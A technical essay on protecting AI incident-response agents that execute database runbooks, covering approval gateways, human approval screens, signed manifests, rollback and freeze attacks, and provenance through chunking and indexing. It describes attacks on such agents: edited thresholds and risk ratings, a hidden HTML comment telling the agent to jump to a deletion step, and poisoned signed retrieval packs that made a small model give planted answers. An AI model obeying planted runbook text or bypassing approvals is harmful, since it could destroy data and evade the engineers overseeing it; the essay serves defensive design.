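The parameters of a command can matter more than the command itself. The S3 outage began when an engineer following an established playbook to remove a few servers entered one input incorrectly. The command removed far more servers than intended, including ones that two other subsystems needed, and S3 took more than four hours to recover fully. The disaster at GitLab came from running the right procedure for the replica on the primary.

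So the rating has to cover the command together with its target and quantities, and software has to enforce the limits. AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a subsystem below its minimum capacity. For step 4, the equivalent tool would block any action on a primary, or on a replica when fewer than two other replicas are healthy.

*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a central service at Google that applies such limits. An engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure, but a faulty query sent all the machines that delivered content to users. In another incident, a script for retiring old switches marked every load balancer of one type as retired because the data it relied on had changed. The service receives the target and the intended action, and replies whether the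 action may go ahead. One rule lets at most 1% of those load balancers in each data centre go out of service per hour.

Limits over time also help when several low-rated steps add up to something dangerous. With ten cells at 85% load, draining one leaves the others at 94%, which they can carry. If two agents working on separate incidents each drain one, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%. Each request is safe on its own, so the gateway has to count actions still in progress. Perot and Schulman's service also stops approving an action if recent approvals of the same kind caused failures.

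Counting is less useful when the steps differ in kind. Suppose an agent moves applications off a replica and then labels the replica "unused" to silence its alarm. Both steps are reversible, but that night a clean-up job deletes all machines with that label, and the company loses the replica though no one approved a deletion.

To prevent this, the gateway has to check what state a plan would produce and which other programs respond to that state. A simple rule would allow only the deletion procedure to apply the "unused" label, and would require the same approvals as step 4. Nobody can list every such combination in advance, so changes that other automation reads should be rated higher than their immediate effect suggests.

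*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies how to show this kind of risk to a human approver. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions about actions proposed by an agent, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained identical facts about the policy and the agent's earlier actions, but one listed the actions by time and the other linked them to their combined consequences. Comparing those two isolates the effect of arrangement. On-call engineers may decide differently from these volunteers.

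If ratings are stored in the runbook's own text, an attacker who changes "6 hours" to "6 minutes" could change "critical" to "low" in the same edit, and the agent would then delete the replica without asking for approval. The gateway should take ratings from a separate store that runbook editors can't change, and treat a step without a rating as critical. It also shouldn't accept a rating from the agent, because the agent's prompt may contain the attacker's text.

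### What an approver can judge in a few minutes

Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that on-call engineers for Google's core infrastructure typically have five minutes to acknowledge an alert, and are then under strong pressure to limit the damage quickly. In the simulated outage they describe, the engineer reads the agent's plan and approves a restart, which fails. This does little harm, because a failed restart leaves the service much as it was.

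Waiting for approval causes the smallest proportional delay in the steps that need approval most. A ten-minute wait makes a 30-second restart take about 20 times as long but adds only about 2% to an eight-hour rebuild.

In those ten minutes, an engineer can confirm that the target is the right machine, that the other replicas are healthy and that no colleague is already working on the problem. The engineer can also check that the risk of the repair matches the severity of the outage, as *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) advises. During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, which caused further failures. If a replica is 40 minutes behind, losing it is probably worse than the lag.

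The engineer can't work out in ten minutes whether 6 hours is the right threshold, or read every script that the rebuild calls, so both checks should happen in the review before promotion.

People also stop reading when they get too many requests. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

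Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, so it has an interest in that comparison. The test also concerned coding, where a dangerous command may be recognizable from its text alone. Deleting a replica, by contrast, can be correct at a lag of 7 hours and harmful at 40 minutes, so a classifier would need the state of the database as well as the command. Still, if two approvers decided independently and were no more careful than the people in that test, both would miss about 75% of dangerous commands.

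Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that people read one substantial proposal more carefully than a stream of small ones, although plans may also contain more to disagree with.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Suppose the replica runbook runs 300 times a year, with ten lag readings and one restart per run, plus 30 failovers and one rebuild over the whole year. Requiring approval for every step would produce 3,331 requests, while the ratings in the table above would produce 31, covering only the failovers and the rebuild.

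### What the approval screen must show

Many approval prompts show a command but not its effect. Approving a short command to run a setup script, for example, permits whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 31 that involved prompts of this kind. In another 80, users had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the number of prompts.

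For step 4, a useful screen might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and its role | Replica 3 of the orders database; not the primary |
| Effect | Deletes 4 TB of data; nobody can undo this |
| Condition | Lag is 7 hours 10 minutes; the approved runbook requires more than 6 hours |
| How often the condition is true | Once in the past year |
| Rest of the system | Two other replicas healthy; expected peak load 72% |
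| Dry run | Last night's backup opens; rebuild takes about 8 hours |
| Earlier actions | Replication restarted at 02:20; failover at 02:45 |
| If nobody acts | Applications continue on another replica |

The fourth line repeats the count that reviewers see before promotion, so that a tired engineer also has a chance to notice a planted threshold. The last line may show that the decision can wait until morning.

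The gateway should fill in this screen from measurements and its own records rather than from the agent's summary, because an agent that has misunderstood the incident will write a summary that supports its mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions, because the two can differ.

An approval should cover one command on one target and expire within minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a single approval from permission for a whole session. It also finds that people approve familiar prompts out of habit or fatigue, so a gateway should keep asking even when similar requests have been approved before. If the lag falls below 6 hours before the deletion starts, the approval should lapse.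 If nobody replies, the gateway should call another engineer and leave the replica alone.

A company can test live approval with false proposals, much as it can test reviewers with flawed edits. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests and suggests recording how long approvers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. The paper argues that if approvals are only a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configured level. In Google's terms, the company would have an L3 agent that it believes is at L2. Test proposals would distract engineers during a real outage, so the company should use them in rehearsed incidents with the same time pressure and approval screen.

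## Signing runbooks and checking that they are current

After two people approve version 14 of the replica runbook, the file passes through a build server, a document store and an indexing program before an agent reads it. Anyone who controls one of those systems could change "hours" to "minutes". A digital signature lets the agent's software detect such a change wherever it happened, provided the signature covers everything that affects the repair. The software needs further checks to find out whether version 14 is still current.

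### A manifest for version 14

A signature on the Markdown file alone would leave out the script that step 4 runs, the risk ratings and the expiry date. Organisations therefore sign a manifest, which is a list of files with their hashes, version, expiry date and other metadata. The manifest for version 14 might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | orders-db/replica-lag | An attacker presents a different signed runbook under this name |
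| Version | 14 | Software accepts version 11 as current |
| Runbook file | replica-lag.md and its SHA-256 hash | Someone changes "hours" to "minutes" |
| Linked scripts | The rebuild script and the two scripts it calls, each with a hash | Someone changes what step 4 does without touching the page |
| Risk ratings | Step 1 low, step 2 moderate, step 3 high, step 4 critical | Someone relabels step 4 as low |
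| Reviewers | The service owner and a backup engineer, with the revision they approved | An investigator can't tell who approved the text |
| Dates | Signed 1 September 2026; expires 30 November 2026 | The runbook stays valid forever |
| Signing keys | Identifiers of both approvers' keys | Software may check the signature with the wrong key |

The ratings are in the manifest rather than on the page because someone who can edit the page can't produce the approvers' signatures.

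Signing starts on the build server, which fetches the revision that the reviewers approved, hashes each file and writes the manifest. Differences in spacing or field order would change the manifest's hash even if the data were the same, so the server puts the manifest into a canonical form, one agreed way of writing it. Each approver's device then hashes the canonical manifest and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the device.

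OASIS prescribes nearly the same steps for CACAO playbooks. The signing software sets aside any existing signatures, adds an object that names the algorithm, puts the playbook into canonical form, hashes it and signs the hash. A reviewer can also countersign by signing the playbook together with the author's signature. OASIS says the signature scheme is now an international telecommunications standard, X.590. But CACAO makes signatures optional, so a company that wants to require them has to set its software to reject unsigned playbooks.

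Ansible, a widely used tool for automating server administration, also calls its files playbooks. Its signing tool hashes the files in a project and signs the list of hashes. A file named MANIFEST.in determines which files are on that list, so the signature does not cover a script that somebody forgot to include.

When an agent requests the replica runbook, the verifying software checks the signature on the manifest and then compares each file with its hash. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, give a rule for the signature check in a system that installs software on robots. For a file m, a hash function H, a signature s, a public key k and a set T of trusted keys, the software accepts m only if

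Verify(k, H(m), s) is true, and k is in T.

The second condition matters because anyone can generate a key pair and make a signature that meets the first. In this system, T is a folder of public keys on the machine that does the checking. An operator adds a signer by copying their public key into the folder and removes a signer by deleting that signer's key.

The signature covers the software package but not the accompanying file that records the signing date, so someone could change that date without breaking the signature. The replica manifest avoids this problem because its dates are signed.

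The model shouldn't run these checks itself, since text in its prompt could cause it to skip them. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a loader outside the model that verifies each skill before releasing it. The model can choose which skill to load but not whether the loader checks it.

The loader must also give the indexing software the same bytes it checked. If the loader verifies a file on disk and the indexing software then reopens that file, an attacker can swap it in between. Qin and colleagues read the file into memory once and use that copy for both the check and the installation. They also repeat the signature check at every installation, which took about 0.2 milliseconds on a Mac.

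### Signing the exact text the agent reads

Suppose the build server removes HTML comments before it hashes the replica runbook, because readers of the rendered page never see them. An attacker adds a comment to the source file telling the reader to start with step 4 if the lag exceeds 6 minutes. The hash stays the same, so the signature remains valid. If the indexing software reads the source file, the agent receives the comment as part of a verified runbook.

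In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) describe a function that normalises program code before hashing by making line endings uniform, reducing each run of spaces to one, and deleting comments. Deleting comments is reasonable for code because they have no effect when the program runs, but a language model reads them along with everything else. *When Skills Lie* (2026), a study of comments hidden in skills, recommends either showing reviewers the full text that the model receives or removing hidden content before the model receives it.

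Spaces can also affect a runbook's meaning. In Markdown, indentation can show that "delete the replica" applies only "if lag exceeds 6 hours". Removing the indentation makes the deletion a separate step that always applies, but a hash that ignores spaces would not change.

A company can hash the raw file, or it can remove comments first and hash the cleaned file. Either method works if reviewers and the agent both read the version that was hashed. The company creates a vulnerability if it signs one version and gives the agent another.

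Leaving whole files unsigned has a similar effect. Arif and colleagues tested AI applications in which a signature covered the model or software package but not the code that formats its answers or that code's settings. An attacker's change to the answers still got through in 75% to 82% of cases in the five main systems. Signing the complete set of files would block the attack because software would reject the altered code.

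### Who holds the keys

Authors and approvers need separate keys because an author's signature shows who submitted the text, while an approver's signature shows that someone with authority accepted it. If the agent's software trusted both kinds of key equally, an author could release a runbook without review. The software should store each key's permitted role and check for an approver's signature before the agent uses the text.

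A threshold signature rule requires a minimum number of approvers, such as two out of three. A higher threshold makes stolen keys less useful but also makes it harder to approve an urgent correction. As an example with invented figures, suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any one key within a year, each approver is reachable 80% of the time, and all of these events are independent. Requiring two of three approvers instead of one lowers the chance that the thief steals enough keys to sign within a year from about 5.9% to 0.12%, but it also lowers the chance that enough approvers are reachable from 99.2% to 89.6%.

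| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Chance that enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 5.9% | 99.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 89.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 51.2% |

Requiring signatures from two of the three keys reduces the risk of theft by a factor of about 50, and the team can still release a correction about nine times out of ten. But if all three keys are on the same build server, a thief can get them all in one break-in, so the threshold adds no protection.

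Qin and colleagues tested rules requiring one signature, two out of three, and three out of three. All three rules detected the same share of attacks. None of the attacks used a stolen trusted key, so the test does not measure the main benefit of requiring more than one signature. The paper's formula also counts valid signatures rather than different signers, so software that followed it literally could accept two copies of one person's signature.

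The Update Framework (TUF) is a widely used design for distributing software updates safely even if an attacker steals some of the keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys and threshold. A company could apply them to its runbooks as follows:

| Role | What it signs | Use for runbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys and threshold for each role | The security team updates the list when approvers join or leave |
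| Targets | The hashes and sizes of files | Approvers release version 14 |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | An attacker can't combine one team's new list with another team's old one |
| Timestamp | The hash and size of the snapshot file | A server re-signs it often, so agents can tell whether their lists are recent |

The targets role can delegate part of its authority. For example, each team's keys might be valid only for files in that team's folder. A key stolen from the office printer team then couldn't sign the database team's replica runbook.

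The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be online for a server to use automatically at regular intervals. A thief with only this key could make old lists look recent but couldn't sign a new runbook. The root keys need the most protection, since whoever controls enough of them can replace all the others. The *tool release metadata* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires a new root file to have enough signatures to meet both the old threshold and its own, so that a thief can't take over by writing a root file with a lower threshold.

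**Signing with a login.** Sigstore, a free signing service for software projects, lets people sign files without keeping a private key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes the process. An engineer or an automated build logs in to prove their identity, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate. The software then signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone who verifies the file checks the signer's identity and the log entry instead of keeping a list of public keys.

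Such a key soon becomes useless to a thief, but anyone who steals the engineer's login session can still obtain a new certificate and sign runbooks. The company therefore has to protect its login system as carefully as it would protect keys.

The log is append-only. People can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection, because each entry contributes to a combined hash that would change. If somebody else signs a runbook with the service owner's identity, the owner can find the entry afterward. The log doesn't block the signature, so it protects only a company that watches for unexpected entries. A public log also shows outsiders which employees approve runbooks and when, so a company may prefer a private one.

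The in-toto system checks the steps that produced a file. According to McCann, the owner writes a layout that lists the expected steps and who may perform each one, and each step produces a signed record. For the replica runbook, the steps could be editing, review, rehearsal and packaging. If the packager uses a file that differs from the one the reviewers approved, the hashes in the two records won't match. Software can then reject the package even though the packager had a valid key.

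None of these signatures shows which document store the agent got the file from. McCann describes an attack called dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package in a public store under the name of a company's private package, with a higher version number. The researcher who documented the method in 2021 used it successfully against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. An agent that searches both a company store and a public collection of runbooks could likewise choose an attacker's "replica-lag, version 99" over the company's own runbook.

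McCann proposes that each store add its own signature and that users record which store is responsible for which names. A simpler defence is to accept a runbook with the identifier orders-db/replica-lag only if the orders database team's approvers have signed it.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Version 11 of the replica runbook is out of date, but its signature is still valid. In a rollback attack, someone presents this old version as the latest. The same thing can happen by accident when an engineer restores a document store from an old backup. To detect either, the agent's software has to remember the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower.

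Qin and colleagues tested this kind of rule against old versions, and tested their software against four other attacks, running each attack 1,000 times. The software refused every package that came from an unknown signer, had been altered, carried a forged signature or came from a signer whose key the operator had removed. It refused 966 of the 1,000 old versions. The other 34 got through because the software incorrectly compared version numbers with extra spaces or suffixes, such as those used for test releases. Without the minimum-version rule, which was off by default, all the old versions would have passed. A runbook can avoid the comparison problem by using whole numbers for its versions, as the manifest above does.

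The stored version number must also survive a restart. Docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, describes a TUF client that stores the latest metadata in a folder so that it can detect rollbacks. If the operator doesn't specify a folder, the client creates a temporary one and deletes it afterwards. An incident agent that starts in a fresh container for each investigation would likewise have no record of version 14 and might accept version 11.

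The security software go-tuf (2022), a TUF client written in Go, also had faulty rollback protection. Its developers fixed it by making the client load its previously trusted metadata before starting an update.

If the company needs the text of version 11 again, it should release the newly approved copy under a new number, such as 16. Lowering the stored number instead would also allow every other old version above the new limit.

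An attacker can also raise the version number so far that legitimate updates look old, which TUF calls a fast-forward attack. Someone who stole enough signing keys could release version 1,000,000 of the replica runbook, and agents would then refuse the team's correction, numbered 15. A rule against implausibly large jumps would prevent this.

An attacker can also hold back new versions. Suppose the team withdraws version 14 because its backup path has changed, but an attacker who controls the network keeps sending agents the old list. The version number never goes down, so the rollback check doesn't help. TUF calls this a freeze attack and limits it with the timestamp file, which expires soon after signing. An early TUF specification acknowledges that an attacker in this position can always block updates. The expiry date lets the software detect that updates have stopped.

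Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this the most controversial part of TUF and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow. The problem is broader for runbooks because it can happen without an attacker. If the nightly job that updates the index fails and nobody notices, agents will keep using the old text, just as they would during a freeze attack.

**Expiry and revocation.** An expiry date limits how long anyone can use a version without a new review. Revocation withdraws a version or a key immediately. In CACAO, only the creator of a playbook can revoke it, and doing so permanently revokes every version. To withdraw only version 14, a company would have to use another method or release the corrected procedure as a new playbook with a new identifier.

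OASIS also does not specify what software should do with a revoked playbook or an old version. Two tools could therefore both follow the CACAO specification even if one runs a revoked playbook and the other does not.

### Update attacks on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, measured how much these extra checks add to signatures and hashes. They ran a question-answering system offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The system retrieved passages from a "knowledge pack", a set of documents with its search index and a signed manifest. A team could distribute its runbooks to incident agents in the same form.

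The first verifier accepted a pack if a trusted key had signed the manifest and every file matched its hash. The second, which the study calls layered, checked the signature only with the key that the manifest named, and that key had to be trusted and not revoked. It also required a version number higher than the installed one, an expiry date in the future, and the same embedding model as the device. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave both verifiers a valid new pack and nine invalid ones.

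| Invalid pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version, issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
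| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| One passage altered | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

Both verifiers accepted the valid pack. The simple verifier also accepted six of the nine invalid packs, including the older version, which corresponds to version 11 of the replica runbook. It detected the altered passage, so it would also detect the planted edit from "hours" to "minutes".

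The table includes the sixth pack because the researchers made a mistake in their first layered verifier. It accepted a signature from any key in its store, which still held a revoked key, and then separately checked whether the key named in the manifest was revoked. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack, write the current key's identifier in the manifest, and pass both checks.

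Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during their own review. They changed the verifier so that both checks use the same key, added the attack to the test and reran all the tests. Each check had worked correctly alone, so tests of the individual checks would probably have missed the problem. A company should test its verifier with false manifests that combine several faults.

The extra checks added almost no time, as the layered verifier took a median of 4.55 milliseconds to verify the valid pack and the simple one took 4.53. The device took 28.8 minutes to compute the embedding vectors for the pack's 950 passages, and 2.7 seconds to load a finished pack with the embedding model. Verification would therefore add no noticeable delay to incident response, even on hardware much slower than a company's servers.

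The test covers only nine attacks, which the researchers chose with these checks in mind, so it doesn't show what share of real attacks the layered verifier would stop. They list several conditions they did not test. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored version number, and updates to the list of trusted and revoked keys must themselves be authenticated. The device must install the same bytes it verified, and a crash halfway through an update must not leave it with the wrong version number. It also has to count versions separately for each pack. Otherwise, installing version 14 of the replica runbook could make the device refuse version 9 of another runbook.

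The researchers generated the signing key on the device itself for convenience. A real system would keep the key elsewhere, because anyone who broke into the device could otherwise sign new packs. Both researchers work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, but they used open-source software for the experiment and published their code and data.

### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

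Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested what happens when the publisher signs false information. They chose 30 questions that a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, had answered correctly from the original pack. For each question they wrote five short passages, in the style of PoisonedRAG, that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack, gave it a new version number and signed it with the current key.

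Both verifiers correctly accepted the pack, because it met every condition they checked. The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave another wrong answer to one.

Checks on the retrieved text and the answers didn't help much either. One check made the system decline to answer if the best search result's similarity to the question was below a threshold, but the planted passages scored above it. Another compared each answer with the retrieved passages, which supported the planted answers. With all of these checks in place, the model still gave 13 of the 14 planted answers.

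The experiment doesn't predict how often an incident agent would follow a poisoned runbook. The model had little chance of answering correctly, because an average of 2.9 of the three passages it received per question were planted. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a set of general questions about Wikipedia articles, and the model was far smaller than the models companies would normally use for incidents. A current large model might detect more contradictions or decline more often. The result of 14 out of 30 also fits a true rate of anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

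It confirms that software can verify a pack correctly and still deliver false text. This would happen if two reviewers didn't notice that "6 minutes" was wrong and signed the replica runbook.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone used a particular private key to sign exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the person had the right to use the key, meant to approve the text, or understood the database, and it doesn't show what the agent will do with the text. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 skills to follow, and 98.6% of the commands the model ran differed from the documented ones. Most of those differences may be harmless, but the signature on the document doesn't cover any of the new commands.

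**Stolen keys.** A thief with one approver's key can sign a harmful runbook if the company requires only one signature. If the thief steals the key on Friday at 6 p.m. and the owner notices on Monday at 9 a.m., agents may accept the thief's runbooks for 63 hours, plus the time the revocation takes to reach every machine. Qin and colleagues describe the revocation delay as a weakness of their system, in which an operator has to delete the key from each machine separately.

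Revoking the key also invalidates the good runbooks that its owner signed, so agents could lose all of them in the middle of an incident. The company might want to keep trusting runbooks signed before the theft, but it can't rely on the date in the manifest, because a thief can sign a false one. A trustworthy date has to come from another source, such as a public log or the document store. McCann has each store record when it accepted a file, and software checks whether the key was valid at that time.

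If the company has no such record, another approver can compare the 200 files with the approved revisions in the repository and sign them again. Software can compare them in seconds. The company should prepare this procedure before it has to revoke a key.

**Dishonest or deceived signers.** In 2024, an attacker hid malicious code in xz-utils, a widely used set of file compression tools. McCann cites this as evidence that signatures don't protect users when an attacker manipulates the person who holds the signing key. The signatures were valid and the version was new, so even the layered verifier would have accepted the files.

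A second signer helps only if that person reviews the change independently, and doesn't help if a dishonest approver can create a second account. The signed record still identifies the accounts involved, so an investigator can find everything else those accounts approved.

### Verification during an outage

An incident agent needs its runbooks most when other systems are failing, and the signing service may be one of them. If the agent's software had to contact that service before opening each runbook, a network failure could leave the agent without instructions for repairing the network.

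A machine can check a signature offline because it needs only the manifest, the files, the public keys and the list of revoked keys, all of which it can store locally. In Qin and colleagues' system, an operator can deliver files on a USB stick, and the machine applies the same checks. A company should store a complete set of verified runbooks, including the linked scripts, wherever its agents run. The set should include the runbook for repairing the signing service, and the company should also keep a printed copy of that runbook.

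The signed review records can be stored the same way, since the approval of version 14 applies until the version expires or the team withdraws it. Approval to run step 4 on a particular replica, however, should expire within minutes, so that the agent can't reuse an old approval even if it can't reach anyone for a new one.

An offline machine can't learn about new versions or withdrawals. The timestamp file limits how old the machine's information may be, and the company must choose that limit. Suppose a server re-signs the file every R hours and each signature is valid for V hours. If the server fails just before it is due to sign again, the last signature remains valid for another V − R hours. An attacker who blocks updates can hide a withdrawal for up to V hours.

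With R at 1 hour and V at 2 hours, an outage could leave agents without a valid timestamp after one hour. With V at 24 hours, they could keep working for at least 23 hours, but an attacker could hide the withdrawal of a dangerous runbook for almost a day. A company can apply the short limit to rebuilds and the long one to steps that do little harm.

Expiry also depends on the machine's clock. If an attacker sets the clock back, an expired runbook can look valid. A clock fault can also make the machine reject a valid runbook as expired. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that version numbers still prevent rollback when the clock is wrong, but that the machine can't use them to detect that someone is withholding newer packs.

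Qin and colleagues offer two settings for handling failed checks. Strict mode refuses packages that are unsigned, come from an unknown signer or fail the hash check. The default mode refuses only packages that fail the hash check, and installs the other two kinds with a warning.

By default, the software accepts unsigned runbooks with a warning, so an attacker who changes "hours" to "minutes" can avoid the check by deleting the signature. An agent may ignore the warning, and so may an engineer who has already seen 20 of them that night. For incident agents, the software should refuse any text without a valid signature and relax other checks only for steps that can do little damage.

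| Failed check | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The signature is missing or invalid, or a hash doesn't match | Nothing from this copy; use a stored copy that passes |
| Someone has revoked the signing key | Nothing until another approver signs the files again |
| The runbook has expired | Read the lag; an engineer must confirm the other steps first |
| The timestamp has expired and the server is unreachable | Steps 1 to 3 with their normal approvals; step 4 only after the database team confirms the version and the backup path |

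In the last case, the replica runbook is probably still correct, and refusing all of it would prolong the outage.

The rules should assume that an attacker may cause the outage. If losing contact with the signing service switched off every check, an attacker could easily get a planted runbook accepted by blocking the network. Under the rules in the table, the attacker would still need a valid signature, and even then the agent couldn't start step 4 without the database team.

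Engineers will sometimes need an exception, for example when the only corrected copy of a runbook has no signature yet. Qin and colleagues provide an override that skips the signature check for one installation. For a runbook, the override should name the incident and the file's hash, require two people, and expire after an hour. The software should record the override locally and send the record to the central log once the connection is back.

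## Keeping provenance through chunking and indexing

The approvers sign version 14 of the replica runbook as a whole file, and the loader verifies it the same way, but the agent may receive only the chunks that a search returns. Mistakes and attacks during chunking and indexing can change what the agent reads without changing the signed file.

### A step that loses its condition

Suppose the indexing software starts a new chunk every 500 characters. Step 4 of version 14 reads "only if lag exceeds 6 hours, delete the replica and rebuild it from the backup". If a chunk ends after "hours", the condition is in one chunk and the instruction to delete is in the next. After a failed restart, the agent searches for ways to rebuild a replica, and the second chunk matches best. The lag is only 40 minutes, but the agent reads an instruction to delete the replica with no condition attached.

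The result is as dangerous as the planted edit to "6 minutes", but no attacker was involved. Every word of the chunk comes from the approved file, and that file's signature is valid.

Many indexing programs repeat the last sentence or two of each chunk at the start of the next, which would preserve this condition. That overlap wouldn't preserve a warning that appears at the top of the page but applies to a step several chunks later, such as "never delete a replica while a backup is running".

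Conditions can also become more common as a team revises its runbooks. D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, counted words in the runbooks from the 17-week AWS trial. Words that express constraints, such as "required" and "never", became 18% more frequent, while the share of verbs that give direct commands fell by 23%. These counts come from one team and don't show whether the runbooks got better or worse. But the more conditions a runbook contains, the more can be lost when software splits it into chunks.

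Chunking rules can prevent the worst splits. *Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) uses a model to divide documents and instructs it never to split numbered steps, however long the procedure is. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) gives a model numbered passages and lets it return only groups of numbers, so it can't change the text. It also tells the model to repeat the parent headings in every group. An author can use such a rule by putting a procedure's condition in its heading, for example "Rebuild (only if lag exceeds 6 hours)".

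A model can still fail to follow these instructions. If the passages are numbered, ordinary software can check that every passage of the approved runbook appears in some group and that all of step 4 is in the same group.

Many embedding models process only the first few hundred words of a text, so the end of a procedure stored as one long chunk may not affect the chunk's vector. The agent might then fail to find the rebuild step when it needs it.

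### Using chunks only to find the runbook

A company can avoid this conflict by searching short chunks but giving the agent the whole runbook. When a chunk matches, the loader reads the document identifier attached to it, fetches the current signed version from the document store, verifies it, and places the full text in the prompt. The chunk's text never reaches the model, so an attacker who alters a chunk can influence which runbook the agent gets, but not the instructions in it.

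The prompt becomes longer, which costs money and gives the model more text to process. This hardly matters for a four-step runbook, but a 60-page manual needs to be split into smaller documents that reviewers approve separately, each with its own conditions.

The loader needs reliable labels on every chunk:

| Label | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Document and version | orders-db/replica-lag, version 14 | The loader knows which runbook to fetch |
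| Hash of the signed manifest | SHA-256 value | Reveals a different text under the same version number |
| Position and chunk hash | Chunk 2 of 2, with its SHA-256 value | Reveals an altered or missing chunk |
| Status and expiry | Approved; expires 30 November 2026 | The search excludes drafts and withdrawn text |
| Embedding model and settings | Name, revision, maximum text length | Someone can recompute the vector later |
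| Time of indexing | 1 September 2026, 14:05 | An investigator can see when agents could first find it |

*Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) shows why the version label matters even when every version is legitimate. It tests models on legal cases using five annual editions of the US federal criminal code and of the federal sentencing manual. Each chunk carries its year and citation, so the search can select the edition that applies to the case, which may not be the newest. A company that runs two releases of its database could filter runbooks by release in the same way.

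Anyone who can write to the index can also change its labels, so the loader must compare them with the signed manifest. *MutMem* (2026) describes an agent memory store that does this kind of check on every search. Before releasing a record, the store verifies the signature and content hash, looks for revoked certificates, and confirms that the record is the current version. If it can't verify the evidence, it withholds the record.

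A system that can't fetch whole documents, perhaps because its agent works from a small local index, can verify a single chunk using a Merkle tree, which lets one signature cover many chunks. Software hashes each chunk, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Approvers sign this last hash, called the root. To check a chunk, a verifier needs only the chunk, the signed root and one neighbouring hash from each level below the root, so checking one of 1,024 chunks requires 10 extra hashes.

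*MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses this method to verify pieces of audio recordings. It hashes each piece together with the recording's identifier and the piece's position, so a genuine piece fails the check if somebody moves it elsewhere. A Merkle proof would show that "delete the replica and rebuild it" came from version 14, but not that the sentence had lost its condition, so the chunking rules are still necessary.

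### Filtering before ranking

Suppose the search returns five results and the software then discards any that aren't approved. A query about replica lag might rank versions 13, 11 and 12 first, followed by the payments team's copy and an old incident report, with the approved version 14 in sixth place. The software would discard all five results, and the agent would get nothing. If the search considers only approved chunks from the start, version 14 comes first.

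Filtering afterwards also leaves more room for programming errors. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries to a system that several teams share. When application code filtered the results, 0.2% of queries returned documents that the user shouldn't see, compared with none when the database restricted the rows. The simulation included filter bugs by design, so 0.2% isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail.

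The simplest way to filter search results is to index only the documents that agents are allowed to retrieve. *ContextNest* places its approval check before the search index and indexes only published, current documents whose hashes are correct. Old versions stay in the document store, where an investigator can read them but an agent's search can't find them.

*ContextNest* also reports that vector search can return different sets of documents for the same query. On 1,060 synthetic documents, a typical fast vector index did so for 80% of 50 repeated queries. The average overlap between sets was 0.611, where 1 means identical. Keyword search and selection by label returned the same documents every time. Fast vector indexes don't compare the query with every chunk, so they can miss a close match.

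An investigator therefore can't assume that rerunning a query a month later will return the text the agent saw. The software should log the identifier, version and hash of everything it places in the prompt. *MutMem* signs such a record for each search, which also includes the order and number of results.

An agent's citations aren't a substitute for this log. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed retrieved documents one at a time and checked whether a model's answer changed. In their worked example, one cited document had little influence on the answer, while seven uncited documents did affect it. This is one example with a small model, but an agent could similarly cite version 14 while also relying on a stale note.

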